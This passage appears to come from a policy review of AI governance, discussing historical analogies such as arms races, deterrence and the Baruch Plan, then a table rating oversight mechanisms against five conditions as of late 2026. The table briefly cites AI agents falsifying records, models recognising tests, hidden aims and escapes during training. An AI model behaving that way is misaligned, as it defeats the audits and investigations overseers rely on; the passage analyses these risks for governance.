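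Others borrowed ideas about rivalry. Stafford and colleagues combined models of arms races with models of patent competition. They found that safety research can sometimes increase the danger by encouraging companies to release a system earlier, and that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted nuclear deterrence into a proposal in which countries would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligent AI. That might discourage a race, but a mistaken attack could start a war.

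History can also make people take bold proposals more seriously. The Baruch Plan failed, but some writers have revived its idea of international control and applied it to AI.

Hatz's search may make such comparisons look more useful than they are. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so writers who found nothing useful in the comparison were less likely to be among the 43.

### Factors and conditions

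For each group of factors, the table marks how well frontier AI meets the five conditions as of late 2026. The marks depend on what each factor needs, so the same fact can help one factor and hinder another. For example, having few developers makes it easier for them to inspect one another but harder to share the cost of a huge insurance claim. Adding up the marks would be misleading, because a single unmet condition can make a factor fail.

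| Factor | Time to correct | Recoverable first failure | Tests that predict behaviour | Few, known producers | Interests favour restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable government | Partly met: California took a year to pass and apply a law, the EU over five | Partly met: voters can punish ordinary failures, but not after a permanent loss of control | Partly met: officials can test models but can't rely on a pass | Partly met: they can find the leading companies, but not everyone who runs a downloaded model | Partly met: the public wants rules, but leaders fear falling behind rivals |
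| Accident investigation | Partly met: developers can fix faults in weeks, but can run thousands of copies within days | Partly met: people have recovered so far, but a stronger system might prevent it | Partly met: investigators study real events, but agents can falsify records | Met: the agent break-ins disclosed in July 2026 came from two known companies | Partly met: companies want to avoid repeats, but frank reports can hurt them in court |
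| Outside approval and inspection | Unmet: models can change within days of an audit | Partly met: gradual release limits harm to customers, but not escapes during training | Unmet: a pass may only mean that the model recognised the test | Partly met: few companies would need a licence, but published models escape control | Unmet: delay costs revenue and may help a rival |
| Insurance | Partly met: insurers can change their terms each year, but models change faster | Partly met: money can repair ordinary damage, but not a permanent loss of control | Partly met: claims reflect real use, but insurers have few so far | Partly met: insurers can inspect known companies, but too few exist to share a huge loss | Partly met: insurers gain from prevention only up to the policy limit |
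| Safety culture and peer inspection | Met: staff can stop unsafe work at once if managers let them | Partly met: near misses teach caution, but repeated luck breeds complacency | Partly met: insiders see more than test results, but can't rule out hidden aims | Met: a handful of companies could inspect one another | Partly met: one company's disaster would hurt all, but they compete for customers |
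| Early restraint by scientists and companies | Partly met: a company can pause at once, but its pauses have been short | Met: people can hold back before anything fails | Partly met: a bad result can justify a pause, but a misleading pass can end it too soon | Partly met: few companies would have to agree, but others are only months behind | Unmet: a company that stops alone loses ground |
| Treaties and verification | Unmet: negotiations take years, while models change in months | Partly met: countries can tighten rules after a small failure, but not after losing control | Partly met: inspectors could count chips, but can't judge a model by its test results alone | Partly met: few companies supply the chips, but anyone can copy a published model | Unmet: the United States and China each fear that limits would help the other |
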